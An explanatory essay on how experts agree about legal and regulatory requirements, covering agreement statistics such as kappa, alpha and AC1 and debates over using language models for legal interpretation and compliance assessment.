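# Expert Agreement on Regulatory Requirements and How Language Models Compare

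## What it means for two experts to agree on a legal requirement

Laws, regulations and technical standards impose requirements, which are things a person, organisation or system must do, be or avoid. A requirement has no effect until someone reads the text, works out what it means and decides whether a particular product or organisation meets it. Lawyers, auditors, inspectors and compliance staff do this work in every regulated industry. Since the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, they have done it for artificial intelligence as well. Companies and researchers have also begun to try large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on the same work.

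Evaluators usually assess a model's work by comparing it with the judgment of human experts, but experts differ. To measure how much they differ, researchers give several people the same texts, ask each to label them independently, and calculate how closely the labels match. Computational linguists call the result inter-annotator agreement, and medical researchers tend to call it inter-rater reliability. There are several ways to calculate it, and they can give very different results for the same labels.

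### Classification and satisfaction

*Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy, 2024) reports a study in which law students labelled 200 provisions from EU regulations. One of the paper's examples is a provision on electronic complaint forms, which begins "The draft shall be accessible and editable by the complainant party". This requirement applies until the complainant submits the completed form. A hypothetical company's online complaints portal saves each draft automatically and lets the complainant reopen it at any time before pressing "submit", but locks the name and address fields after the first save.

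A lawyer who wants to know whether the portal is lawful has two decisions to make. One is how to classify the provision, which means deciding what kind of statement it makes and to whom it applies. Van Dijck and colleagues distinguish obligations (conduct that is not optional), permissions (conduct that is optional, under a freedom that someone can revoke), prohibitions, powers (the ability to impose obligations, permissions or prohibitions on others) and rights (entitlements that belong to a person or position). The word "shall" suggests an obligation, but the provision mentions only the complainant, who benefits, so the reader has to infer that the duty falls on whoever runs the portal. A different reader might call it a right of the complainant. The difficulty in the study was instead whether the words about submission form a separate condition. One annotator marked them as one, and Van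 Dijck and colleagues saw arguments for and against doing so.

The other decision, a satisfaction judgment, is whether this portal meets the requirement. For that, the lawyer needs facts about the portal as well as a reading of the text. Suppose two fields of a draft are locked. One lawyer may still call the draft "editable" because the complainant can change the substance of the complaint, while another may disagree because the complainant can't correct a mistyped address.

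Experts can agree on one decision and disagree on the other. Two lawyers can both find that the operator has an obligation but disagree about the locked fields. They can also disagree about whether the provision states an obligation or a right but both conclude that the portal falls short. In a compliance assessment, assessors judge whether a system satisfies each requirement that applies to it, so they have many chances to disagree. If two assessors had an independent 0.9 probability of agreeing on each of ten requirements, they would agree on all ten only about 35% of the time.

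### From raw agreement to Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Suppose two lawyers label 100 clauses as "obligation" or "not an obligation". Both say "obligation" on 80 clauses and both say "not" on 6. On 7 clauses only the first lawyer says "obligation", and on another 7 only the second does. They agree on 86 clauses, so raw agreement is 0.86.

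That figure is less reassuring than it looks because each lawyer called 87 of the 100 clauses obligations. Two people who applied the label that often would agree on most clauses without reading any of them. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) discusses a case in which 95% of items belong to one category. Chance alone then produces agreement on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than guessing. Chance agreement also depends on the number of categories. Two raters who choose evenly at random agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Raw agreement figures from studies with different labeling schemes are therefore not comparable.

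Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Write Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement one would expect by chance. The most that two raters could achieve beyond chance is 1 − Pe. What they actually achieved beyond chance is Po − Pe. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Cohen estimated Pe from how often each rater uses each label. In the example, each lawyer labels 0.87 of the clauses "obligation" and 0.13 "not". If their choices were independent, both would say "obligation" on 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.757 of the clauses and both would say "not" on 0.13 × 0.13 = 0.017. Pe is the sum, about 0.774. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.38.

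With a different mix of clauses but the same number of disagreements, the lawyers might both say "obligation" on 43 clauses and both say "not" on 43. They disagree on the other 14, with each lawyer saying "obligation" on 7 of them. Raw agreement is still 0.86, but each lawyer now uses each label half the time, so Pe is 0.5 and kappa is 0.36 / 0.5 = 0.72.

| | Mostly obligations | Even mix |
|---|---|---|
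| Both "obligation" / both "not" / split | 80 / 6 / 14 | 43 / 43 / 14 |
| Raw agreement | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Clauses that at least one lawyer marked "not" | 20 | 57 |
| Of these, clauses that both marked "not" | 6 | 43 |

The last two rows show that the drop in kappa reflects real disagreement. In the first set, when one lawyer thinks a clause is not an obligation, the other usually disagrees. The raw agreement figure obscures this because it includes the 80 easy clauses.

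A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. The value depends on how chance agreement is estimated, and Cohen's method is one of several. For a table with raw agreement of 0.7, Artstein and Poesio get 0.348 with Cohen's kappa and 0.341 with Scott's pi, an older coefficient that pools the two raters' category frequencies into one distribution. A third coefficient, S, treats all categories as equally likely and gives 0.4.

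### More raters, missing labels and scales

Cohen's kappa works for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa handles larger groups by counting the pairs of raters who agree. Three raters form three pairs per item, so a unanimous item scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3, because only one pair agrees. The average of these scores over all items replaces Po, and the pooled share of each label determines Pe. Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, and Artstein and Poesio regard its name as an unfortunate accident. It also requires the same number of ratings for every item.

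Krippendorff's alpha has no such restriction. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected if labels had no connection with the items. The coefficient works for any number of raters, even if some raters skipped items. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) treats alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters with complete, unordered labels. This is slightly imprecise, since alpha pools the raters' labels as Scott's pi does, but the difference is often negligible. In the first set of clauses above, alpha is 0.384 and kappa is 0.381.

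With alpha, the researcher can also decide how much each disagreement counts. For categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For scores on a scale, the usual choice is the squared distance between them, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Krippendorff works through a small data set with four observers, twelve items and seven missing values. For the same set of answers, alpha is 0.743 if the numbers are treated as names for categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as points on an evenly spaced scale.

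Weighted kappa applies the same idea to Cohen's coefficient. Linear weights make the penalty proportional to the distance between two scores. Quadratic weights square the distance, so a gap of four points is penalized sixteen times as heavily as a gap of one. Weighting suits scales on which near misses are harmless, but it can produce a high kappa for raters who never give the same score. For example, suppose two auditors score 100 systems for compliance from 1 to 5. The first gives each score from 1 to 4 to 25 systems, and the second always scores one point higher. Raw agreement is zero and unweighted kappa is −0.23, yet kappa is 0.33 with linear weights and 0.71 with quadratic weights. If the pass mark is 4, the auditors reach opposite verdicts on the 25 systems that the first scored 3. Readers therefore need to know the pass mark to interpret a weighted kappa for satisfaction judgments.

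### How high is high enough

Researchers often translate the coefficients into words. The most common scale comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. On this scale, the two lawyers' agreement is fair in one set of clauses and substantial in the other. Krippendorff set stricter thresholds for alpha. He considers data reliable at 0.80 or above, and thinks data between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions.

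These thresholds are conventions. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, though they recommended them as a practical guide. No statistical theory makes 0.61 different in kind from 0.60, and Artstein and Poesio cite work showing that the choice between individual and pooled chance models can by itself move a result across the 0.67 threshold. A sensible threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake, so a kappa of 0.7 may be good enough for sorting clauses into a searchable index but too low for deciding who pays a fine.

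Sample size matters at least as much as the verbal label. James considers it essential to report a confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, with any coefficient. Legal studies tend to be small because experts' time is expensive, and in a small study a few of the experts' labels can move the result from one end of the scale to the other.

### Rare labels in a real legal study

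Legal data are often lopsided. Most clauses in a statute may be obligations, or most of the systems under review may comply. The choice of agreement coefficient can then determine what a study appears to show, as in *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026). The study tests whether language models notice when a legal citation fails to support the claim attached to it. Verma took real citations from CLERC (court opinions) and BriefMe (legal briefs) and corrupted some by swapping in another case or page. Three legal analysts with litigation experience then judged whether each citation in a sample was "on point". The task resembles a satisfaction judgment because the analyst checks whether a document does what it is supposed to do.

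All three analysts labelled the same ten citations from each collection. On CLERC, they were unanimous on nine, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 and a Gwet's AC1 (another agreement coefficient) of 0.88. On BriefMe, they were unanimous on eight, with a Fleiss' kappa of −0.07, which is worse than chance, and an AC1 of 0.85.

The BriefMe figures fit a set in which 28 of the 30 labels were the same. Eight citations then score 1 and two score 1/3, so observed agreement is 0.867. Because the labels are so lopsided, chance agreement under Fleiss' formula is 0.876, slightly higher than observed agreement, so kappa is negative. The CLERC figures fit a split of about 19 to 11, which leaves much more room for agreement above chance.

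AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet devised for such situations, has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement (Pe) differently. With two labels, Gwet's Pe is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of either label. It is at most 0.5 and shrinks as the labels become more lopsided, while Fleiss' estimate grows. The two estimates always add to 1 when there are two labels. For BriefMe they are 0.124 and 0.876. For the lawyers with 80 shared obligations, AC1 is 0.82 and kappa is 0.38. For the evenly mixed clauses, both are 0.72.

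Verma takes the high AC1 as a sign of real agreement and the negative kappa as an artefact of imbalance. Some medical literature supports this reading. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes the same pattern in constructed data. When raters agree only on the common label, kappa can go negative while AC1 stays close to raw agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a measure such as AC1 when one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases.

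But AC1 can also mislead when one label is much more common than the other, as in the BriefMe data. Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, simulated annotations of seizures in newborns, where seizure-free recording far outweighs seizures. Once the common label outnumbered the rare one by more than about ten to one, AC1 stayed above 0.9 even when a rater got every rare case wrong, while the kappa-type coefficients fell to zero. The ratio in BriefMe is 14 to 1. An analyst used the rare label only twice, and no colleague agreed either time. The data therefore show that the analysts agree about the common label, but not whether they can agree on the rare one.

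Ten citations were too few to settle the question. If one more analyst had joined one of the two dissents, Fleiss' kappa would have risen from −0.07 to 0.26, and if all three had chosen the dissenting label for that citation, it would have been 0.71. AC1 would have stayed between 0.84 and 0.91. It is better to publish the full table of labels and calculate agreement for each category separately, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises for a related coefficient. This matters in compliance work because the assessment is meant to find breaches, and a breach may well be the rare label.

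The verbal scales can also give the same ratings different labels, depending on the coefficient. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) compared pairs of clinicians who diagnosed personality disorders. For one pair's set of diagnoses, kappa was 0.565, which is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, while AC1 was 0.757, which is "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* concludes that the two coefficients are not comparable and that the Landis and Koch labels should not be applied to AC1.

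### Consistency and correctness

Van Dijck and colleagues measured both agreement between annotators and each annotator's consistency with their own earlier answers. After the three annotators had finished, they relabelled 20 of the 200 provisions, apparently without remembering them. For obligations, their kappas with their own earlier answers were 0.39, 0.54 and 0.56. Agreement among the three on the full set, before any revision, was higher, with an alpha of 0.69. That is an odd result, and the researchers infer that the annotators saw more than one labelling as justified. But the relabelled sample was small, and it contained so few permissions that one annotator had a raw self-agreement of 0.91 for permissions and a kappa of exactly 0.

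For rights, the pattern was reversed. Each annotator was fairly or perfectly self-consistent (0.62, 1.00 and 1.00), but alpha among the three was only 0.50. We would expect this if each had a settled but different idea of what a right is, although each marked no more than three rights in the 20 provisions. Low self-agreement may come from slips, fatigue or an ambiguous text. Raters who are self-consistent but disagree with each other are more likely to have a genuine disagreement, which remains after they correct their slips because the text supports more than one reading.

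Neither kind of consistency guarantees a correct answer. Statisticians distinguish reliability, the consistency of a measurement, from validity, which *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) defines as correctness relative to a desired standard. In Artstein's example, a mercury thermometer that varies by 0.1 °C is more reliable than an infrared one that varies by 0.4 °C. If the mercury thermometer's scale were printed three degrees too high, it would still be the more reliable of the two, but every reading would be wrong. Similarly, Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be mistaken.

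Labelling guidelines can produce this effect on their own. Annotators told to mark every sentence with "shall" as an obligation will agree almost perfectly, but they will mislabel the provision that certain lawyers "shall become entitled" to practise in another member state, which van Dijck and colleagues use as their example of a right. More generally, James points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines can raise agreement, and that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material instead of careless work.

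Measuring correctness requires a standard, which is hard to find in law. A later court ruling might serve, but most provisions never reach a court on the exact point at issue. Researchers therefore usually score a model against a reference label, typically the majority, median or negotiated verdict of experts. That score measures something different from how often the experts agree with one another, even when both appear as percentages.

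Verma's study used a different kind of standard, because Verma knew which citations were corrupted. Each analyst labelled 23 citations per collection. On BriefMe, two analysts gave the expected answer about 91% of the time and the third about 70%; on CLERC, the figures were 96%, 92% and 77%. As Verma acknowledges, a citation to the wrong page can still happen to support the claim, so an analyst who departed from the expected label was not necessarily wrong.

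## Four views on expert disagreement and automated legal judgment

When an expert disagrees with the reference label, researchers have to decide whether the expert made a mistake or has a defensible reading that the rest of the panel did not share. If the reading is defensible, a model that gives the same answer has not made an error either. Writers on law and AI hold at least four views on how to interpret such disagreement, and each leads to a different standard for a model to meet before anyone relies on it. The views overlap, and several of the writers below would accept parts of more than one.

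### Disagreement as error

The simplest view is that most provisions have a best reading. Competent people miss it when they are tired, skim a definition or don't know a relevant fact, and a panel of experts cancels out most of these mistakes. A model that matches the panel can do much of the panel's work.

Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024), in *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, apply this to contract review. They work for Onit, a legal software company, and they announce that "the era of LLM dominance in legal contract review is upon us". Their method assumes there is a best reading. Senior lawyers checked ten procurement contracts against a playbook, a list of standards that a client wants its contracts to meet. For each standard, they decided whether the contract met it and which clause settled the question, and the majority verdict became the reference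 label. Junior lawyers, outsourced reviewers and six language models then did the same task, and any answer that matched only a minority of the senior lawyers counted as wrong. This is a reasonable way to treat a playbook, since the client wants the same clause handled the same way every time. Martin and colleagues also limit their claim to high-volume work that firms already outsource or give to junior staff, and they endorse another scholar's caution about wider uses.

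Courts also interpret contracts, where they try to determine what the parties meant. American judges and scholars have long argued over whether to stick to the words, which is cheap and predictable, or to admit evidence about the background, which may be fairer. Arbel and Hoffman, in *Generative Interpretation* (2024), propose a middle path in which a court would give a language model the contract and a limited amount of context, and use it to estimate what the parties intended. They think models could become "the new workhorse of contractual interpretation", though they set out the models' limitations and recommend ways to work around them. In a later post, *Contract MadLibs*, Hoffman acknowledges the common suspicion that AI outputs are "super plausible, but you can't quite ever know if they are right".

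Some lawyers would extend the idea to judging. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, consulted a chatbot about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, as the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* recounts. He concluded tentatively that believers in ordinary meaning should consider whether such models "might—might—inform the interpretive analysis". The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky went much further that June. *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes his account of asking Anthropic's Claude to decide 37 Supreme Court cases. Claude reached the Court's result in 27, and in the other ten he "frequently was more persuaded by Claude's analysis than the Supreme Court's".

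Unikowsky's result is some evidence against the idea of a best reading. He calls Claude's departures from the Court "invariably reasonable", which suggests that those cases had more than one reasonable outcome. But the Supreme Court mostly takes cases that have already divided lower courts, so its cases are a poor guide to ordinary provisions. The idea of a best reading is much more plausible for those.

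Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, makes the most radical argument. Kieffaber imagines a new republic in which human legislators write the laws and a model called Judge.AI applies them. A citizen can describe a planned action and learn exactly how Judge.AI would rule on it. Textualists hold that judges should follow the words of a statute. Kieffaber argues that they ultimately want predictability, so to be consistent they must welcome Judge.AI, which is more predictable than any human court. Kieffaber thinks textualists have no business raising objections about justice or humanity, because those objections are moral ones.

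Kieffaber assumes the hard part, telling readers, "Don't fight the hypothetical, assume it works." In the hypothetical, the model already reads statutes far better than the median federal judge and is perfectly neutral. But citizens could also plan around a Judge.AI that misread a statute the same way every time, so Kieffaber's argument depends at least as much on consistent answers as on correct ones.

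In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue for automating compliance checks on AI systems. An AI system may contain dozens of models from outside suppliers, and its developers change it constantly, so it may be different by the time a human team finishes assessing it. Marino and Lane propose an automated "Inspector" that repeatedly checks the system against the law and a "Mechanic" that fixes any violations the Inspector finds. They expect this to be faster than human review, and more accurate because it removes "the potential for human error". They are especially worried that the Inspector could pass a system that breaks the law, because the violation would then go unrepaired.

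Marino and Lane would test an Inspector on a collection of AI systems, some compliant and some not, labeled by human experts. They concede that this requires an objective answer for each system, and that real "gray areas" in compliance would jeopardize "the value and viability" of the whole project. They leave open the empirical question of whether such gray areas exist.

### Disagreement as part of law

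Braun (2023), in *I beg to differ*, observes that much of what courts do is settle disagreements about what texts mean. People who label legal texts for machine learning would be expected to disagree sometimes too. Yet in every data set Braun examined, the researchers had removed all traces of disagreement from the final labels, often without explaining how. Frenda and colleagues, in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, describe the single "gold standard" label as the dominant approach to annotated language data in general, not just legal texts.

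Suppose three lawyers label 100 provisions, agree on 70 and split two to one on the other 30. After a majority vote, all 100 labels look equally firm. A model that sided with the minority on the 30 split provisions would score 70%. So would a model that sided with the majority on those 30 but misread 30 of the provisions on which the lawyers agreed. Anyone choosing between the two models would want to tell them apart, and could do so from the individual labels. Braun therefore recommends reporting and handling disagreement better, not abandoning labels.

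H. L. A. Hart, who taught jurisprudence at Oxford, gave the best-known philosophical account of why such splits occur. In a 1958 article, he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this feature of legal rules their open texture.

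Hart gave two reasons why careful drafting cannot remove the indeterminacy of rules. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and because of this they have not fully settled their own aims. Those who banned vehicles from the park wanted quiet, but they never decided how much quiet to give up for a child in an electric toy car. When that case arises, an official has to choose between the competing interests. Hart thought this choice is a use of discretion, guided by reasons but not dictated by the rule. He also thought a legal system should want some discretion, because rules that settled everything in advance would settle some cases badly.

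The complaints portal from the previous section illustrates both the core and the penumbra. If it erased every draft overnight, no lawyer would call the drafts "accessible and editable". If it locks only the name and address fields, lawyers may reasonably differ. Hart was equally firm about the core, and criticized theorists who inferred from hard cases that rules never bind. So his account implies that a model could be reliable on most provisions, and that nobody should count the remaining disagreement as error.

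Ronald Dworkin, who succeeded Hart in the Oxford chair, rejected the idea that the law provides no answer in hard cases and judges must therefore choose one. His standard example was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that no one should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin took this to show that law contains principles as well as rules, and that principles bind judges even where no rule settles the matter.

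From this, Dworkin developed a theory that most hard cases have a right answer, one better supported than its rivals, even if no one can demonstrate which it is and able lawyers continue to disagree. He imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and ability, who works out the set of principles that best fits and justifies the statutes and precedents as a whole, then decides the hard case as those principles require. Hart disagreed in a postscript published after his death, maintaining that the law is sometimes incomplete and that judges must then make new law within limits.

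If Dworkin is right, a provision can have a best reading even when experts disagree about it. This gives some support to treating disagreement as error, but little practical help, because the right answer depends on the quality of the argument and two lawyers out of three can both be wrong. Discarding the third lawyer's label could discard the right answer. Hart would also object to discarding it, because he thinks the third lawyer may not have made a mistake. Both theories predict that experts will disagree in hard cases, so agreement figures cannot show which theory is right.

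Anyone who wants to preserve disagreement still has to remove careless errors first, such as overlooking the word "not", because they don't reflect different interpretations. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* used a revision round and repeated labelling to remove such errors.

### Reasons as well as labels

Suppose two reviewers both conclude that the complaints portal breaks the rule on drafts. One argues that the complainant's name and address are part of the draft, so a portal that locks them does not leave the draft editable. The other wrongly believes that the rule prohibits automatic saving. Any agreement coefficient counts this as a match, but only the first reviewer could defend the finding to the company or in court, and only the first is likely to be right about the next portal.

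A third objection to label-matching applies even where every expert gives the same answer. On this view, a lawyer who interprets a provision has to justify the reading by methods that other lawyers accept. For EU law, the Court of Justice looks at a provision's wording, its context and the objectives of the legislation. *Can AI Really 'Interpret' the Law?*, a post on the University of Bristol's law research blog, explains that such doctrinal methods serve to justify the meaning that lawyers accept or are most likely to accept. People can then work out their obligations in advance. The post criticises generative AI because lawyers have no comparable method, not even a weak one, for deciding what counts as using it well.

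Finck (2026) argues in *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law* that existing benchmarks mostly measure ancillary and paralegal tasks, and that none can show whether a model performs doctrinal reasoning, "the interpretive core of legal work". She grants that models now write legal text "of at least median quality". She sees the lack of a test for doctrinal reasoning as a legal problem as well as a scientific one, because the EU AI Act requires "appropriate accuracy" of high-risk AI used in the judicial domain, and without such a test nobody can say what that requirement means in practice.

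In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) apply the distinction between reliability and validity to language models. They see a "reliability gap", because a small change to the prompt can reverse a model's answer, and an "epistemic gap", because a model's prediction about text may not match how the relevant community of speakers understands the words.

Grimmelman and colleagues are particularly critical of arguments like Unikowsky's. They argue that people accept judicial opinions because an opinion normally records a principled path from the sources to the conclusion. A model can produce a persuasive opinion without following such a path, so persuasiveness is no longer good evidence that the path exists. They call the result "Potemkin interpretation". Still, they claim that models are not yet fit for judicial chambers, and allow that someone may eventually close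 both gaps. *Against AI Jurisprudence*, by Pruss and Allen, is a related attack on the hope that models can make judging more objective by supplying empirical evidence of what legal words mean.

One reply is that human judges may not reason as their opinions suggest either. Eric Posner of the University of Chicago, who has compared AI and human judges in experiments, raised this in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he warned that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, but he also described a gap between how courts publicly justify decisions and how judges actually make them. It is unclear why such a gap should disqualify a model but not a judge.

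The better answer is probably that reasons do more than report a mental process. When a judge publishes reasons, the losing party can challenge them on appeal and lawyers can hold the court to them in later cases. People could check a model's reasons for these purposes without knowing how the model arrived at them. Posner himself wants people to remain responsible for close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Posner and Saran (2025) therefore conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support human judges, not try to replicate them. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) reaches a similar compromise, with current tools for simple cases and longer-term research for tasks that require discretion and reasons others can check.

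### Agreement as the work of institutions

Some scholars of regulation think that institutions largely create expert agreement through the way they draft rules, train staff and organize discussion. In the arguments so far, agreement is instead something to discover about a text.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, developed this argument from years of watching nursing-home inspections. They distinguish rules, which prescribe a specific action in specific circumstances, from standards, which set a goal and leave the means open. One Australian standard reads "The dignity of residents is respected by nursing home staff". Comparing inspections in Australia and the United States changed the Braithwaites' minds about whether inspectors agree more readily on precise rules than on broad standards. They had expected so, as most people would, and recall being "rather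 embarrassed" by the Australian standards when they described them to American regulators.

The Braithwaites argue that precision causes problems when regulators apply it everywhere. Each time someone complains that a broad standard is vague, the authorities split it into narrower ones, and eventually inspectors face more provisions than they can remember. American inspectors had over a thousand, so they formed an overall impression of a home and then looked for a provision under which to cite the problem. Two inspectors with the same impression could easily cite different provisions, or different numbers of them. The Braithwaites conclude that "the pursuit of the reliability of parts causes the unreliability of the whole". The Australian teams had 31 standards, few enough to discuss one by one, and had to explain each rating to the home's managers.

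The text of the standards therefore only partly explains the agreement. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the Australian standards together, and nearly all the directors of nursing had taken a course on them. People who had argued about what "dignity" required came to share an understanding that they could not have got from the word alone. The Braithwaites describe this as the achievement of "one little domain of regulation for a very short period of history", and they don't regard consistency as the most important aim of regulation.

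Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, and Becky Elias, who manages food inspection for Seattle and King County, make a similar case for peer review. In a 2016 essay for the *Boston Review*, they describe a New York inspector who cited a cocktail bar because she thought its menu warning about raw egg was inadequate. After an outcry, the health department overruled her. In Seattle, two inspectors watched the same restaurant prepare Caesar dressing with raw egg and disagreed about whether to cite it. Ho and Elias doubt that telling inspectors to reread the code would resolve such disagreements, because the federal model food code runs to nearly 800 pages and inspectors usually work alone. In a randomized trial, they instead had inspectors visit restaurants in pairs, score them independently and discuss the differences. This improved consistency.

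The idea draws on democratic experimentalism, a school of thought that Ho set out to test in *Does Peer Review Work?* Its supporters hope that officials who examine one another's work will become more consistent without a more detailed rulebook. Ho and Elias cite federal judges who met weekly in the 1960s to discuss sentences, and contrast this practice with the sentencing guidelines that came later.

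If this view is right, an agreement score depends on who is reading the text and when, as well as on the text itself. Two lawyers who have never met might disagree about a provision of the AI Act, but five years later trained inspectors with a shared manual might all apply it in the same way. A benchmark built from the lawyers' labels would then be out of date, even though the law had not changed. But discussion can also spread a mistake if inspectors defer to a senior colleague or settle on whatever reading is easiest to apply.

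### Where the views part

The views differ on five points that evidence can at least partly address. One is how much experts agree. If disagreement is mostly error, agreement should be high, and most remaining disagreements should disappear when experts recheck their work. If Hart is right, experts should agree almost completely on many provisions and keep disagreeing about a smaller group of them, even after correcting their errors. Distinguishing these patterns requires results for individual provisions, not just an average kappa.

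If agreement rises after discussion, people may have corrected mistakes or created a new convention. A better test is whether groups that train separately reach the same answers. The Braithwaites suspected that inspectors from different Australian states would not, which suggests that local convention explained some of the agreement among inspectors.

The views also differ on whether models match experts, and on what a match would prove. Martin and colleagues treat a match as a reason to give the work to models. Braun's argument implies that a figure for overall agreement means little until researchers report separately how models do on items where experts are unanimous and items where they are divided. Finck would want to see the models' reasoning even if they matched experts perfectly.

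Kieffaber and Grimmelman disagree sharply about AI judges, but both of their views require a model's answers to be stable. A citizen cannot plan around a Judge.AI that changes its ruling when the question is reworded. Kieffaber thinks predictable rulings are enough, while Grimmelman and colleagues think a court must also show how it reached its conclusion.

The last question is whether human agreement limits what models can achieve. Some researchers treat it as an agreement ceiling, meaning that a model's score cannot meaningfully exceed the rate at which experts agree with one another. Marino and Lane expect automated checks to improve on error-prone human reviewers, which assumes that human agreement is not a hard limit. For a follower of Hart, a very high score on provisions that divide experts may show only that the model has learned one panel's preferences. The Braithwaites' argument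 implies that any ceiling would move as institutions train people and revise the rules. Dworkin's theory allows a model to be right where most experts are wrong, but scoring the model against those experts' labels would count its right answer as a mistake.

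## How far trained readers agree on what a provision requires

Researchers can begin to separate slips from genuine disagreement by asking readers to check their own labels. Readers will usually add a prohibition they overlooked, but will leave the label alone if they see no prohibition in the text. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, the source of the complaint-form example, describes one of the few studies of legislation that included this step.

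### Two hundred provisions of EU law

Van Dijck and colleagues started from 10,000 randomly chosen EU regulations and dropped those with fewer than ten provisions, which are more likely to be amendments or repeals. They drew 200 provisions from the rest, at most one per regulation, and paid eight third-year law students of eight nationalities to label them. In the first training round, every student looked for all the types of label at once and made many mistakes, so the researchers split the work. Two students marked definitions, cross-references and quantities, and three marked conditions, consequences and exceptions. The other three marked obligations, permissions, prohibitions, powers and rights, along with the people and bodies involved.

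Training took three months, at four to eight hours a week. The students went through more than ten rounds, labelling a few articles in each and discussing the results. In some rounds they chose provisions they expected to disagree about. The researchers kept revising the guidelines until they concluded that the remaining disagreements did not come from different understandings of them. The students then labelled the 200 provisions independently, which took each student another 30 to 50 hours.

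In a blind revision round, the researchers then showed the students where they disagreed, but not what anyone else had marked. A student in a group of three did not know which colleague disagreed, or whether the others would change their labels, which made it hard to defer to the most confident person in the group. Finally, one of the researchers acted as arbiter, reviewing the remaining conflicts and correcting labels that seemed to misapply the guidelines.

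| Type of statement | Passages marked per student | Alpha at first | Alpha after blind revision | Alpha after arbiter | Chance that a second student marked the same passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 400–453 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 88% |
| Permission | 62–74 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 81% |
| Prohibition | 12–15 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 73% |
| Power | 18–29 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 41% |
| Right | 14–21 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 50% |

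The counts and the last column describe the labels after blind revision. The last column estimates the chance that a second student also used a label that one student had used. This chance is p + alpha × (1 − p), where p is the share of all passages that carry the label, taken from the counts. For powers it is only about 41%, even though raw agreement was 0.90.

The results for prohibitions fit the view that disagreement is mostly error. Two students marked eight and nine prohibitions at first, and the third marked fourteen. After revision, the counts were twelve, thirteen and fifteen. The first two students had apparently missed some prohibitions and found them once they knew where to look. There is no sign that revision brought the students closer together on rights. One student ended up with five more rights than before and another with four fewer, and alpha fell slightly, though the fall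 may mean little with so few rights in the sample.

### An obligation or a power?

Students often disagreed about sentences such as "Member States shall establish a legal and administrative framework to ensure that", followed by some goal. Such a sentence could be marked as a power, because a state that creates a legal framework imposes rules on others, or as an obligation, because "shall" gives the state no choice. The guidelines do not resolve this, since their own example of a power describes a member state that "must establish a framework of deterrence and sanctions", which is also worded as an obligation.

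The two readings are compatible, because a state can have a duty to use its power to legislate. Two lawyers who chose different labels might well give the government the same advice. Much of the disagreement about powers therefore seems to concern the labelling scheme more than the law, and it also differs from the borderline cases in Hart's penumbra. Van Dijck and colleagues accept that their guidelines need work for powers and, to a lesser extent, rights. The label can still matter, because a company that builds a checklist by extracting every obligation from a regulation will miss any duty that the annotators labelled as a power.

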